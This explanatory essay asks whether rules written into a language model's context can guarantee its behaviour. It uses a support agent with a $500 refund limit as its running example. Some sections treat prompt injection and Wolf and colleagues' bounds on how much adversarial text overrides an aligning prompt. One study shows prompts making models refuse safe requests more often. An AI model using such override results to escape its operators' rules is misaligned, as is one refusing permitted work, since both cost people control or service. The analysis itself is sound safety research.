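# Can rules placed in a language model's context guarantee its behaviour, or only make it more likely?

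## What is rule injection, and what would count as a guarantee?

Rule injection means placing written rules in the text that a language model reads before it answers or acts. For example, a company writes its refund policy into the instructions of its support chatbot, or a software team keeps a file of coding conventions that its AI coding tool reads at the start of every session. Neither retrains the model. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that prompting does not change a model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds to any input. Prompting changes only the context, and through it the activity inside the network.

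Such rules are very easy to write and take effect at once, which is why they are popular. Neither fact shows that a model will follow them, and people who say it will can mean very different things.

Suppose an online shop uses a customer-service agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools. These tools are programs that do things like look up an order or pay out money. The agent may refund up to $500 and must escalate anything larger to a manager. A sample prompt in the documentation of Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company, gives a support agent the same limit and the same duty to escalate.

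### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token represents roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's family of models. The rule "Do not process refunds above $500; escalate them to a manager" is therefore about 18 tokens long.

Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network gives "all", "the", "your" and "that" raw scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. A function called softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which yields probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then draws one word at random according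 to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It appends the word to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of a few hundred words consists of a few hundred draws, each depending on the ones before.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are by dividing the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token every time, so the same context should always give the same reply, though Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Even perfect repeatability would not make the agent follow its rules, because it could overpay the same customer every time it received the same request.

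The context window is all the text the model can take into account at one time. Real Python's *context window* entry lists what shares this space: the system prompt, the conversation so far, the definitions and results of tools, attached files, the user's latest message, and the model's own output, including its reasoning. The 18 tokens of the refund rule may sit among tens of thousands of others, and they affect the reply in the same way as the rest, by influencing the probabilities of the next token.

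### Where the rules enter

The obvious place for the $500 limit is the system prompt, the operator's instructions that the software puts before whatever the user types. A customer who asks about a parcel never sees this text, but the model processes it together with the question. System prompts can be long, and Jurafsky and Martin give the length of Claude Opus 4's as 1,700 words.

The shop might instead keep the limit in a policy document that the agent opens when it needs to. The rule then arrives partway through the work, as the result of a tool call, and the facts that trigger it may arrive separately. Many scenarios in *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in simulated workplaces, are built this way. In one, a finance procedure requires two signatures before a payment, and only the payment tool shows that one is missing. In the shop's case, the policy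 document sets the limit, the order system shows a $620 laptop, and the agent has to check one against the other.

Rule files are a third route, most familiar from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. According to Anthropic's documentation, the contents go into a user message after the system prompt. If the shop ran its agent on similar software, it could put the refund limit in a rule file.

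Some rule files load only under a condition. Claude Code lets a team attach a rule to a path pattern, and the rule enters the context when the agent reads, writes or edits a matching file. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a rule that code handling outside requests must validate its input. That rule does not load while the agent works on documentation. The shop could likewise attach its limit to a folder of return cases. This would save room in the context, but an agent that paid a refund straight from the chat, without opening a case file, would not have the rule in its context.

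Cursor's *Rules*, the documentation of another coding tool, describes four settings for when a rule loads: always, when a matching file is in the context, when a user mentions the rule by name, or when the agent decides from a short description that the rule is relevant. Under the last setting, even loading the rule depends on a model's output.

*SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on building personal agents, groups these mechanisms into file-based injection, where documents load at the start of a session, and programmatic injection, where code assembles the text while the agent runs. The code might repeat a critical constraint after compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) instead sort by location and authorship, and count six "instruction surfaces" in a coding agent: the platform's built-in defaults, the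 system prompt, tool descriptions, descriptions of reusable skills, project files, and the user's request. Different people write these, often without seeing each other's text. For example, a payments supplier could provide the shop with a refund tool whose description mentions its own limit.

### What "guarantee" can mean

Suppose the shop's payment program rejects every refund above $500 that comes from the agent. If the model requests a $5,000 refund, no money moves. This is a guarantee by construction, meaning that something outside the model enforces the property whatever the model outputs. To verify the guarantee, somebody has to inspect or test the program's check and establish that the agent has no other way to move money. They also have to ask whether the check captures the rule the shop intended, since a program that looks at each payment separately will pass two refunds of $310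 on one $620 order.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the client software enforces settings regardless of what Claude decides, whereas rule files are "context, not enforced configuration", with "no guarantee of strict compliance". To block an action outright, Anthropic directs users to a hook, a handler that runs at a fixed event such as a tool call. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, describes four layers, of which only the first is advisory: instructions, permission rules, sandboxing and isolation by the operating system. Soldani calls confusion between the layers the most common cause of loss of control. This is a practitioner's judgment unsupported by a count of incidents, but the distinction itself follows from how the software works.

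A statistical bound is weaker but still definite. For example, tests might show with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the limit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for a refund above $500, for English-language chats like last quarter's, with this model version and this prompt. Supporting that claim requires enough trials drawn from the stated conditions, a reliable way to score each trial, and some reason to believe that the conditions still apply after launch. Even if the claim is true, a shop with 200,000 such requests a year could make nearly 200 forbidden payments.

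Lee and colleagues supply some of these ingredients. Their code scores violations from audit logs and the state of the server after the run, and ignores the agent's own account of what it did. They also compute 95% confidence intervals for their comparisons by randomly resampling their 97 scenarios 10,000 times. These intervals indicate how much a result might change with a different set of scenarios built the same way. The intervals don't set an upper limit on violations at any particular company, because the researchers didn't sample any company's tasks or customers.

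Another kind of promise is best effort. Anthropic writes in its documentation that Claude reads a rule file "and tries to follow it", and in its June 2026 guide that Claude will follow a prohibition "most of the time". The guide lists long sessions, ambiguous situations and prompt injection as circumstances in which a rule can fail. Prompt injection is text in a document or tool result that is meant to make the model follow someone else's instructions. To back a best-effort promise, a vendor only has to show that it trained and tested the model to follow such rules. The promise has some value to a buyer, but it specifies no rate of compliance, so one forbidden refund, or arguably even fifty, would not show that the vendor had broken it.

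An administrator of Cursor can tick a box labelled "Enforce this rule", which stops team members from switching the rule off. This keeps the rule in the context, but whether the model will follow it remains as uncertain as before, and Cursor tells customers not to make AI guidance their only security control. Anthropic similarly lets an organisation install a rule file that individual developers cannot exclude from the list of files to load, although a session started with all rule files turned off skips it too. Both products therefore offer something close to a guarantee by construction, but only that the rule will be delivered to the model.

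### Per-rule rate and all-rules rate

Compliance can be measured per rule or across all rules at once. The per-rule rate is the share of individual rules that the model follows, averaged over rules and responses. The all-rules rate is the share of responses, or of whole tasks, in which the model follows every rule that applies. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, reported both, as "instruction-level" and "prompt-level" accuracy, for instructions that a simple program can check, such as a minimum word count. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) uses the abbreviations SSR and HSR for the same two rates.

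Here are five invented responses from the shop's agent, scored on four rules that apply to all of them.

| Response | Refund limit | Only this customer's orders | No product recommendations | Case number stated | All four kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kept | kept | kept | broken | no |
| 2 | kept | kept | broken | kept | no |
| 3 | kept | kept | kept | kept | yes |
| 4 | kept | kept | kept | broken | no |
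| 5 | broken | kept | kept | kept | no |

The agent passed 16 of 20 rule checks, a per-rule rate of 80%, but kept all four rules in only one of five responses, an all-rules rate of 20%. If all four breaches had been in one response, both rates would be 80%. When *k* rules apply to every response and the per-rule rate is *p*, the all-rules rate can be anywhere from 1 − *k*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative, up to *p*. With 20 rules and a per-rule rate of 95%, the range is 0% to 95%. A vendor who publishes only the per-rule rate therefore tells readers little about how often a response follows every rule. Neither rate measures harm, since both count the forbidden refund in response 5 the same as a missing case number.

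A model's compliance rate also depends on whether it includes chats where the rule doesn't apply. If ten of 1,000 chats involve a request above $500 and the agent wrongly pays five of them, it kept the refund rule in 99.5% of all chats but in only half of those where the rule had anything to forbid. Huang and colleagues leave inapplicable rules out of the denominator for this reason. They also note that a model may keep a rule only because it would have behaved that way anyway, so they compute a separate score for rules that oppose the model's unprompted habits, which they identify in part by running tasks with the rule withheld. This distinction matters to a shop that wants to know whether its next rule will change anything, but a shop that cares only about outcomes can ignore it.

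Measured compliance also depends on the unit being scored. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, scores both single turns and whole conversations, and a conversation passes only if every turn satisfies every applicable rule. A ten-turn conversation with one breach therefore scores 90% by turn but fails as a conversation. For an agent, the natural unit is usually the finished task, because getting the other steps right does not undo a payment that broke a rule.

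Even a mechanical check involves choices about what counts as following an instruction. Zhou and colleagues use the example of an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A reply with that line in bold type fails a literal comparison, so they added a loose score, which tests the reply again after removing formatting, the first line or the last line. The loose score accepts harmless variations, but it can also pass a reply that broke a word limit, because removing a line can bring the reply within the limit.

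### How a rule fails

If the agent refunds $620, the shop can't learn why from the compliance rate. The rule may never have reached the model. Claude Code skips a CLAUDE.md file larger than 4 MiB. When a file that loads on demand exceeds a size limit (40,000 characters with a context window of 200,000 tokens), Claude Code passes on only the beginning, with a note telling Claude to read the rest. A rule tied to a folder may not have reloaded since compaction. Cursor ignores files in its rules folder that have the wrong extension, and in a thread on the company's forum, *Rules not being applied as expected*, a reply to a user's complaint says it is a known issue that file-matched rules are applied inconsistently. Better wording fixes none of these problems, but logging helps, and Claude Code can record which rule files loaded, when and why.

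In other cases, the rule was in the context window but the model missed it, and nothing in its output reflects the rule. In others, the model noticed the rule and broke it. "Noticed" here means only that the model's own text states the rule before the breach, not that the model intended to break it.

Lee and colleagues separate these cases in two steps. Code first checks whether the last line of the relevant section appeared in a tool result, to determine whether the agent received the rule. For a sample of runs, a judge model (a language model that assesses another model's output) then checks the transcript to see whether the agent stated the rule in its reasoning before it acted. Stating the rule is good evidence that the agent had registered it, but failing to state it is weaker evidence that the agent had not, because a rule can influence a model's output without appearing in its reasoning.

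*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether a model can restate the rules it violates. A user repeatedly presses the model to improve a research proposal that must respect fixed constraints. After each of the first five turns, the model is asked in a separate copy of the conversation to restate the constraints word for word, and the answer never enters the main conversation. Kruthof classes a run as "knows-but-violates" if the last restatement is at least 80% accurate and a judge model finds that the final proposal stretches or violates a hard constraint. Such a run shows that the model could reproduce the rule on request at about the time it departed from it, though this is not a test of memory, because the original brief stays in the context throughout. The restatement rules out the possibility that the rule never reached the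 model, but it does not show that the rule played any part while the model was writing the proposal. Some "knows-but-violates" runs may therefore be cases in which the model received the rule but missed it.

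## Can a rule in the context do more than change probabilities?

If the shop's agent has a $500 refund limit and a customer requests $620, the only correct action is to escalate, but the agent may still do something else. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) present a formal model in which the context can logically force an answer while the decoder, the step that turns the model's scores into text, still gives other outputs some probability. They prove that a context can force a unique answer that the model rarely produces, and that a model can nearly always produce the right answer even when nothing in its context settles the question. A rule's logic therefore doesn't guarantee the output, because the rule can only affect the output through the model's scores.

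### Softmax never reaches zero

Written out with the temperature, the softmax step that turns the model's scores (also called logits) into probabilities is:

P(*v*) = e^(*s*(*v*)/τ) / Σ e^(*s*(*u*)/τ)

Here *s*(*v*) is the score of token *v*, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token *u* in the vocabulary. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, reach the same result by showing that softmax solves an optimisation problem that rewards both high scores and spreading probability widely. The reward for spreading becomes infinitely steep as any one probability approaches zero, so the solution gives every token a positive probability.

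A rule in the context can change the scores, but not this function. Suppose the agent's next token for the $620 refund must be either "approve" or "escalate". Without the rule, "approve" scores 3 logits lower than "escalate", so its probability at a temperature of 1 is 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%. If the rule lowers its score by 8 more, the probability falls to 1/(1 + e¹¹), about 0.0017%. This cuts the odds of approval by a factor of almost 3,000, but in 100,000 such responses the shop should still expect about 1.7 forbidden approvals, and the chance of at least one is about 81%.

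Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and an agent can break the limit in many different wordings. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, write out the general case. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Adding up these products for all the responses that break a rule gives the probability of a violation. Every factor is positive under softmax, so the total is above zero if even one violating response fits within the length limit. (Computer arithmetic does round tiny values to zero, but with the usual 32-bit numbers this happens only when a token is roughly 100 logits behind.)

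So under ordinary sampling, no wording of a rule can reduce the probability of a violation to exactly zero. This is a fairly weak result, because the same argument applies to outputs too unlikely for a shop to plan for, such as a soup recipe in reply to a question about a parcel.

### Truncation and temperature zero

Many systems, however, don't sample from the full softmax distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* highest-scoring tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both give every other token a probability of exactly zero.

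Take three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0, an example that Ji and colleagues use. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. Top-p sampling with *p* = 0.9 drops the last token, because the other two already make up more than 96%. If that last token was the forbidden one, it cannot occur in this context. But if the forbidden token was at the top, truncation has raised its probability from 71% to 73%. Ji and colleagues also describe sparsemax, which produces zeros without a preset cutoff, and show that whenever a token survives, so does every token with a higher score. All these methods remove tokens from the bottom of the model's own ranking. The rule helps only if it has pushed the forbidden token far enough down. (Software can also remove tokens according to an outside criterion, which is called constrained decoding, but then the software enforces the rule and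 the text in the context does not.)

Temperature zero is the extreme case, as it keeps only the top token. In the two-token example, it reduces the probability of the forbidden approval from 0.0017% to zero. But the shop's chats vary. Suppose that 998 out of 1,000 are like the example, while the other two have some odd phrasing or history that gives "approve" a probability of 60%. The shop should then expect about 1.2 forbidden approvals with ordinary sampling, and exactly two at temperature zero.

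Sampling is random, so the same context can lead to different replies. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness in principle, but the shop still does not know which contexts will arrive or which of them will make the forbidden token the most probable. A vendor who says that the agent is deterministic is claiming only that the same context will always get the same reply.

Even that claim often fails in practice, as Anthropic warns its customers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to the way servers group requests. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Batch size depends on traffic,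 which the customer cannot see. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), a difference in the last bit can change the chosen token when the two top scores are close. The model then generates every later token from different text. Thinking Machines researchers sent the same request 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different replies, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, according to a blog post, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*.

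Engineers can fix this by making the order of additions independent of batch size. SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, has an optional mode that does this (*Same Request, Different Answer*, 2026). The mode helps an engineer reproduce a forbidden refund, but it doesn't prevent one. Some customers can't set the temperature to zero anyway. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

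### A probability small enough to ignore

A better reply is that the probability of a violation doesn't have to be zero in practice, only negligible. An attacker has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of guessing a random 128-bit key on the first try, and banks accept that risk. If a forbidden refund were that unlikely, the difference between a rule in the context and a true guarantee would not matter in practice. But the figure for the key is reassuring because anyone can calculate it from the way the key was drawn, and nothing a customer types will change it. A negligible violation rate would have to be known and stable in the same way.

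For a single prompt, BEAVER, a program built by Wadhwa and colleagues, can put firm bounds on the probability that a model's response breaks a rule. It searches a tree of possible responses, repeatedly taking the most probable unresolved branch. If the response on that branch is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all the next tokens. If the response is complete, BEAVER applies a fixed check for violations. Suppose the responses that passed the check account for 90% of the probability, those that failed for 2%, and the unresolved branches for 8%. The true violation rate then lies between 2% and 10%, with no sampling error, and further search can only narrow this range.

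BEAVER needs much more computation to establish the very low violation rates the shop would want. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would have to find passing responses that together account for more than 99.999% of the probability, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. It also needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which the developer has but a shop that rents the model usually doesn't.

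The bound also covers only one prompt. To cover many, Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random from a chosen distribution and computed a confidence interval for the share that were risky. They counted a prompt as risky if the probability of an acceptable response fell below a set threshold. They tested five open models on privacy, code security and toxicity. For every model and task, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution were risky, with 95% confidence. This bound is statistical, unlike the mathematical bound for a single prompt, and holds only for the distribution they sampled.

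Numerical noise changes a tiny probability very little. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several chip types, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Softmax explains much of this pattern, because a small change in a token's logit changes its probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, and that factor is largest when *p* is 0.5. If noise moved the forbidden token's logit by 0.1, the 1.7 expected violations per 100,000 would change by about 10%.

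Larger changes come from the software and from the inputs. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the software that ran the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "fingerprint" with each reply to help customers notice changes in the system. If the fingerprint changes, the shop's old measurement may be out of date, and the shop would have to measure again.

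The effect of the rule may also vary from chat to chat. Suppose the rule that lowers the forbidden token by 8 logits lowers it by only 2 in 1% of chats. The probability of a forbidden approval in those chats is 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.67%. The expected number of violations per 100,000 responses then rises from 1.7 to about 8.3, and the unusual 1% of chats accounts for four fifths of them. A shop that studied only typical chats would underestimate violations by a factor of five. One possible cause of this variation is length. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) proves for an idealised class of models that a fixed prompt's direct influence on the next token fades towards zero as more text follows, though the bound is too loose to be informative at the lengths Xiang measured.

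### How much text can override a rule?

The hardest inputs are those written to defeat the rule. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, such inputs always exist, and they give an upper limit on the length of the shortest one.

They score each sentence on some behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and describe a model by the average score of the next sentence it would produce. They then write the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

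P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is fixed before any prompt arrives, and in well-aligned models it is very small but not zero. A prompt changes the effective weights by Bayes' rule, so text that is more probable under one component shifts weight towards it. For example, a polite and careful system prompt is evidence for P₊.

The results also depend on how quickly evidence accumulates with each sentence. This table gives the ranges that Wolf and colleagues consider possible for the LLaMA models, and the last column sets up an example.

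| Symbol | Meaning | Possible range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt | ln(1/α): 18–30 | ln(1/α) = 24 |
| β | lower limit on the average evidence for P₋ in one sentence drawn from P₋ | 5–20 | 10 |
| γ | upper limit on the average score of P₋ after any prompt | below 0 | any |
| ε | how close to γ the whole model's average score must come | free choice | 0.01 |
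| \|s₀\| | length of the aligning prompt, in sentences | free choice | 10 |
| β′ | upper limit on the average evidence for P₊ in one sentence of the aligning prompt | β′/β: 2–3 | β′/β = 2 |
| σ | how much that evidence varies, per sentence | σ/β: 0.35–1 | σ/β = 0.5 |
| δ | probability that the result fails for a randomly drawn aligning prompt | free choice | 0.1 |

Theorem 1 concerns a model with no aligning prompt, the authors' term for text such as a system prompt that an operator places first to improve behaviour. There is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than

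(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4].

In the example, the bound is (24 + 4.6 + 1.4)/10, or 3 sentences. The ill-behaved component starts with a weight α of about 1 in 26 billion, so its log-odds are −24. Each sentence can add about 10. After three sentences, the log-odds are about +6, so the ill-behaved component outweighs the other by about 400 to 1. Better training before deployment raises the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of α. Making α a million times smaller would add only 1.4 sentences.

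Theorem 2 adds an aligning prompt, which is where written rules come in. The sufficient length becomes

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ) + ln 4] + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1.

With ten sentences of aligning text, the bound is 2.8 + 20 + 5 + 1, or about 29 sentences. The second term is 20 because each aligning sentence can supply twice as much evidence for good behaviour as an opposing sentence supplies against it, so ten sentences take about twenty to undo. Across the ranges in the table, the bound is roughly 1 to 7 sentences without the aligning prompt and 26 to 48 with it.

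On this account, the amount of opposing text needed to overcome rules in the context grows in proportion to the rules' length, but it stays finite for rules of any finite length. Wolf and colleagues show that the agent's own well-behaved replies in a conversation also act as aligning text, so the user needs more words to overcome them. Generating many replies and choosing the best-behaved one helps much less. With 100 replies, it adds less than half a sentence to the first bound in the example. Setting the temperature to zero or using top-p sampling doesn't prevent the bad behaviour, because the whole distribution, including its top-ranked tokens, has moved to the ill-behaved component.

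Wolf and colleagues also tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023, for the trait of agreeableness. In their fitted curve, the ratio of ln(1/α) to β was 3, which roughly matched the number of sentences after which the model's behaviour changed. A default aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

This result may not apply to the shop's model. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the result also needs two strong assumptions, that the parts remain distinguishable however long the text gets and that the ill-behaved part stays bad after every possible prompt. A real model may not contain such a part. Wolf and colleagues had no way to extract one, so they estimated the parameters from separately trained models used as stand-ins. They measured general traits, not obedience to a spending limit, and the values for current models could be quite different.

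The theorems also show only that the necessary text exists, not how likely a customer, or even a determined fraudster, is to write it. A bound of 29 sentences is an upper limit on the shortest prompt that works, so a shorter one may work too. The text also has to fit in the context window. Twenty-nine sentences fit easily into the windows of current models, but the theorems might not apply to a shop that accepted only very short messages. The theorems concern only the model's output, so they do not apply to a limit that the payment program enforces.

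*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers an ideal predictor that averages over a class of possible sources of text. For any source in the class, a long enough prompt can make the predictor match that source as closely as desired over a continuation of any fixed length. If one of the sources always keeps the rules, a long prompt could bring the predictor very close to full compliance. But the match is still approximate, other people can add text after the prompt, and the prompt may have to be very long. The paper leaves open whether short prompts can achieve this for a universal predictor, which covers every computable source.

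Another limit applies even without an attacker. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) studies a system in which the prompt carries only limited information about which task the user has in mind. When the tasks differ too much for any single response pattern to suit them all, some error remains no matter how much data the system has learned from. For example, if the shop allows refunds of $500 for private customers and $2,000 for trade customers, and nothing in the context shows which kind of customer is writing, the agent will treat some of them wrongly however well it follows its instructions. More emphatic wording would not help, but adding a customer-type field might.

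### What system prompts change in practice

A rule that makes a forbidden action less likely is less useful if it also makes the agent less likely to do what it should. For example, an agent that rejects every refund request never breaks the $500 limit. When a rule reduces violations, the model may have become better at distinguishing allowed requests from forbidden ones, or it may just refuse more often.

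Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these effects. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. A refusal of an unsafe request counts as a hit, and a refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. If *H* is the hit rate, *FA* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a rate into the matching position on a standard normal curve, then

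*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)].

The first quantity, *d*′, is discriminability, which measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The other, *c*, is the response criterion, which measures bias. A lower *c* means the model is more ready to refuse any request. Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, so that *d*′ is 2.56 and *c* is 0. With a new system prompt, it refuses 97% of unsafe requests and 25% of safe ones. Now *c* is −0.6 and *d*′ is still 2.56, so the model has become stricter but no better at telling the requests apart.

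Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. They wrote each priority at three levels of clarity (vague, explicit, and explicit with a fallback for uncertain cases), with three wordings per level. They gave the same requests to 13 models under the different prompts. For the refusal analysis, ten open models received 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 each because of cost. A small language model then classified each response without seeing the request or the system prompt.

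They report effects as partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors have been set aside.

| Factor | Effect on discriminability (*d*′) | Effect on criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Priority in the system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the system prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The choice of model mattered far more than anything in the prompt. The average criterion was lowest, at 0.302, for prompts that put refusal first and highest, at 0.553, for prompts that put answering first. All 13 models shifted in the same direction between these prompts. If discriminability (*d*′) stays at 2.4, near the study's average, models would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones with refusal first, compared with about 74% and 4% with answering first. Clearer prompts also made models more willing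 to refuse, lowering the criterion from 0.506 to 0.435 and then 0.363, while discriminability barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

The wider results look much like the softmax argument on a larger scale, with system prompts making a behaviour more common but not certain. Across about 2.4 million responses, prompts that put clarification first raised the share of clarifying replies from 32.3% to 47.4%, and prompts that put refusal first raised the share of refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%. These are not compliance rates, because many of the requests did not call for the behaviour.

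The samples for the three frontier models are too small to say much about each one. But when Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted the analysis to the same 28 requests for all 13 models, the prompt's priority and clarity still affected the criterion more than they affected discriminability. The labels are a bigger weakness. One human rater checked 105 responses from the frontier models and agreed with the final label on 69%. Most disagreements were over replies that decline but offer a safe alternative. The analysis counts these replies as non-refusals, so mislabelling them could affect both the criterion and discriminability.

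The finding also may not apply to every kind of rule. Most of these prompts told models how to treat requests whose danger they could already judge to some extent. The shop's limit gives the agent a fact it could not otherwise know. Without that limit, the agent has no basis for treating $450 and $620 differently, so adding it should improve discrimination. An instruction to "be careful with refunds" is closer to what Gupta and Tanwisuth tested. A shop that sees fewer forbidden payments after adding that instruction should check whether the agent has also started turning away customers who are owed $80.

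## How does compliance change as rules are added?

Suppose the shop's support agent keeps each of its rules with probability *p* = 99%, and breaking one rule doesn't change its chance of breaking another. The probability that it keeps all *k* rules is then *p*ᵏ, which is 90% for 10 rules, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. To keep all 100 rules in 99% of responses, the agent would need to keep each rule about 99.99% of the time, breaking it in only about one response in 10,000.

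This calculation assumes that the per-rule rate stays the same as rules are added and that failures are independent. In most experiments the per-rule rate falls as the list grows, so the all-rules rate drops faster than the calculation predicts. But failures also tend to occur together, so more responses follow every rule than if failures were independent at the same per-rule rate.

### Long lists of words

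*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called IFScale. A model has to write a business report that contains between 10 and 500 specified words, such as "accountability" or "strategy", and a program searches the report for each one. The researchers tested 20 models, with five runs at each list length. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68% of the words when the list had 500.

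Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then got worse. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily from the start. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped most of the words early and levelled off at around 7% to 15%. On long lists, models mostly left words out and occasionally used the wrong form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Some reasoning models also became very slow. OpenAI's o4-mini took 12 seconds with 10 words and 436 seconds with 250.

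These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In May 2026 Arize reran the test and published the results as *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three models from the original study scored within 3 percentage points of their earlier results on short lists and within about 10 at 500 words. The newer models scored 100% at 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find where they failed.

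DeepSeek V4 Pro began leaving out words when the list reached about 750, and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on a list of 5,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on lists of up to 5,000 words, and GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words up to that length, apart from one dip at 4,000. The models also failed in new ways. A safety filter blocked many of the requests to Claude because the lists happened to contain combinations of words that looked dangerous. On the longest lists, Gemini used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical.

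Arize sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and it ends its post by saying that long instruction files are now "a verification problem", the kind of problem its products address. But it has published its code and data, and the improvement is too large to be explained by a few lucky runs. The exact thresholds are uncertain because Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5, some of them trials.

Both studies report per-rule compliance rates. A rate of 100% means the model kept every rule, but at 99% with 5,000 required words, the average report is missing about 50 of them.

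A rule to include a word is also unusually easy to follow. The model can put the word anywhere, and nothing it writes later can break the rule. But the shop's ban on product recommendations has to hold in every sentence, and a length limit depends on the whole reply. Arize presents its result as evidence that long instruction files can work, but acknowledges that it doesn't prove models follow every kind of instruction in them.

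### Rules of different kinds

Compliance falls much sooner when the rules are more varied. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on ManyIFEval, a benchmark of 216 writing tasks, each with one to ten rules about things like keywords, length, punctuation and letter case. They kept the task the same as they added rules, and used only rules that can all be followed at once.

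GPT-4o followed a single rule 94% of the time. Given five rules, it followed all of them in 57% of responses, and given ten, in only 21%. If the per-rule rate had stayed at 94%, multiplying it across ten rules would give an all-rules rate of about 54%. But the per-rule rate fell to 85%, and 0.85 to the tenth power is about 20%, close to the measured 21%. For this model and these rules, multiplying per-rule rates predicts the all-rules rate well if the per-rule rate is measured with the same number of rules.

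Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used newer models and harder rules. Her benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, combines up to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types, and a program checks each one. A sample prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight characters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Vasileva tested 15 models and found that the average per-rule rate with *k* constraints closely followed

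72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1).

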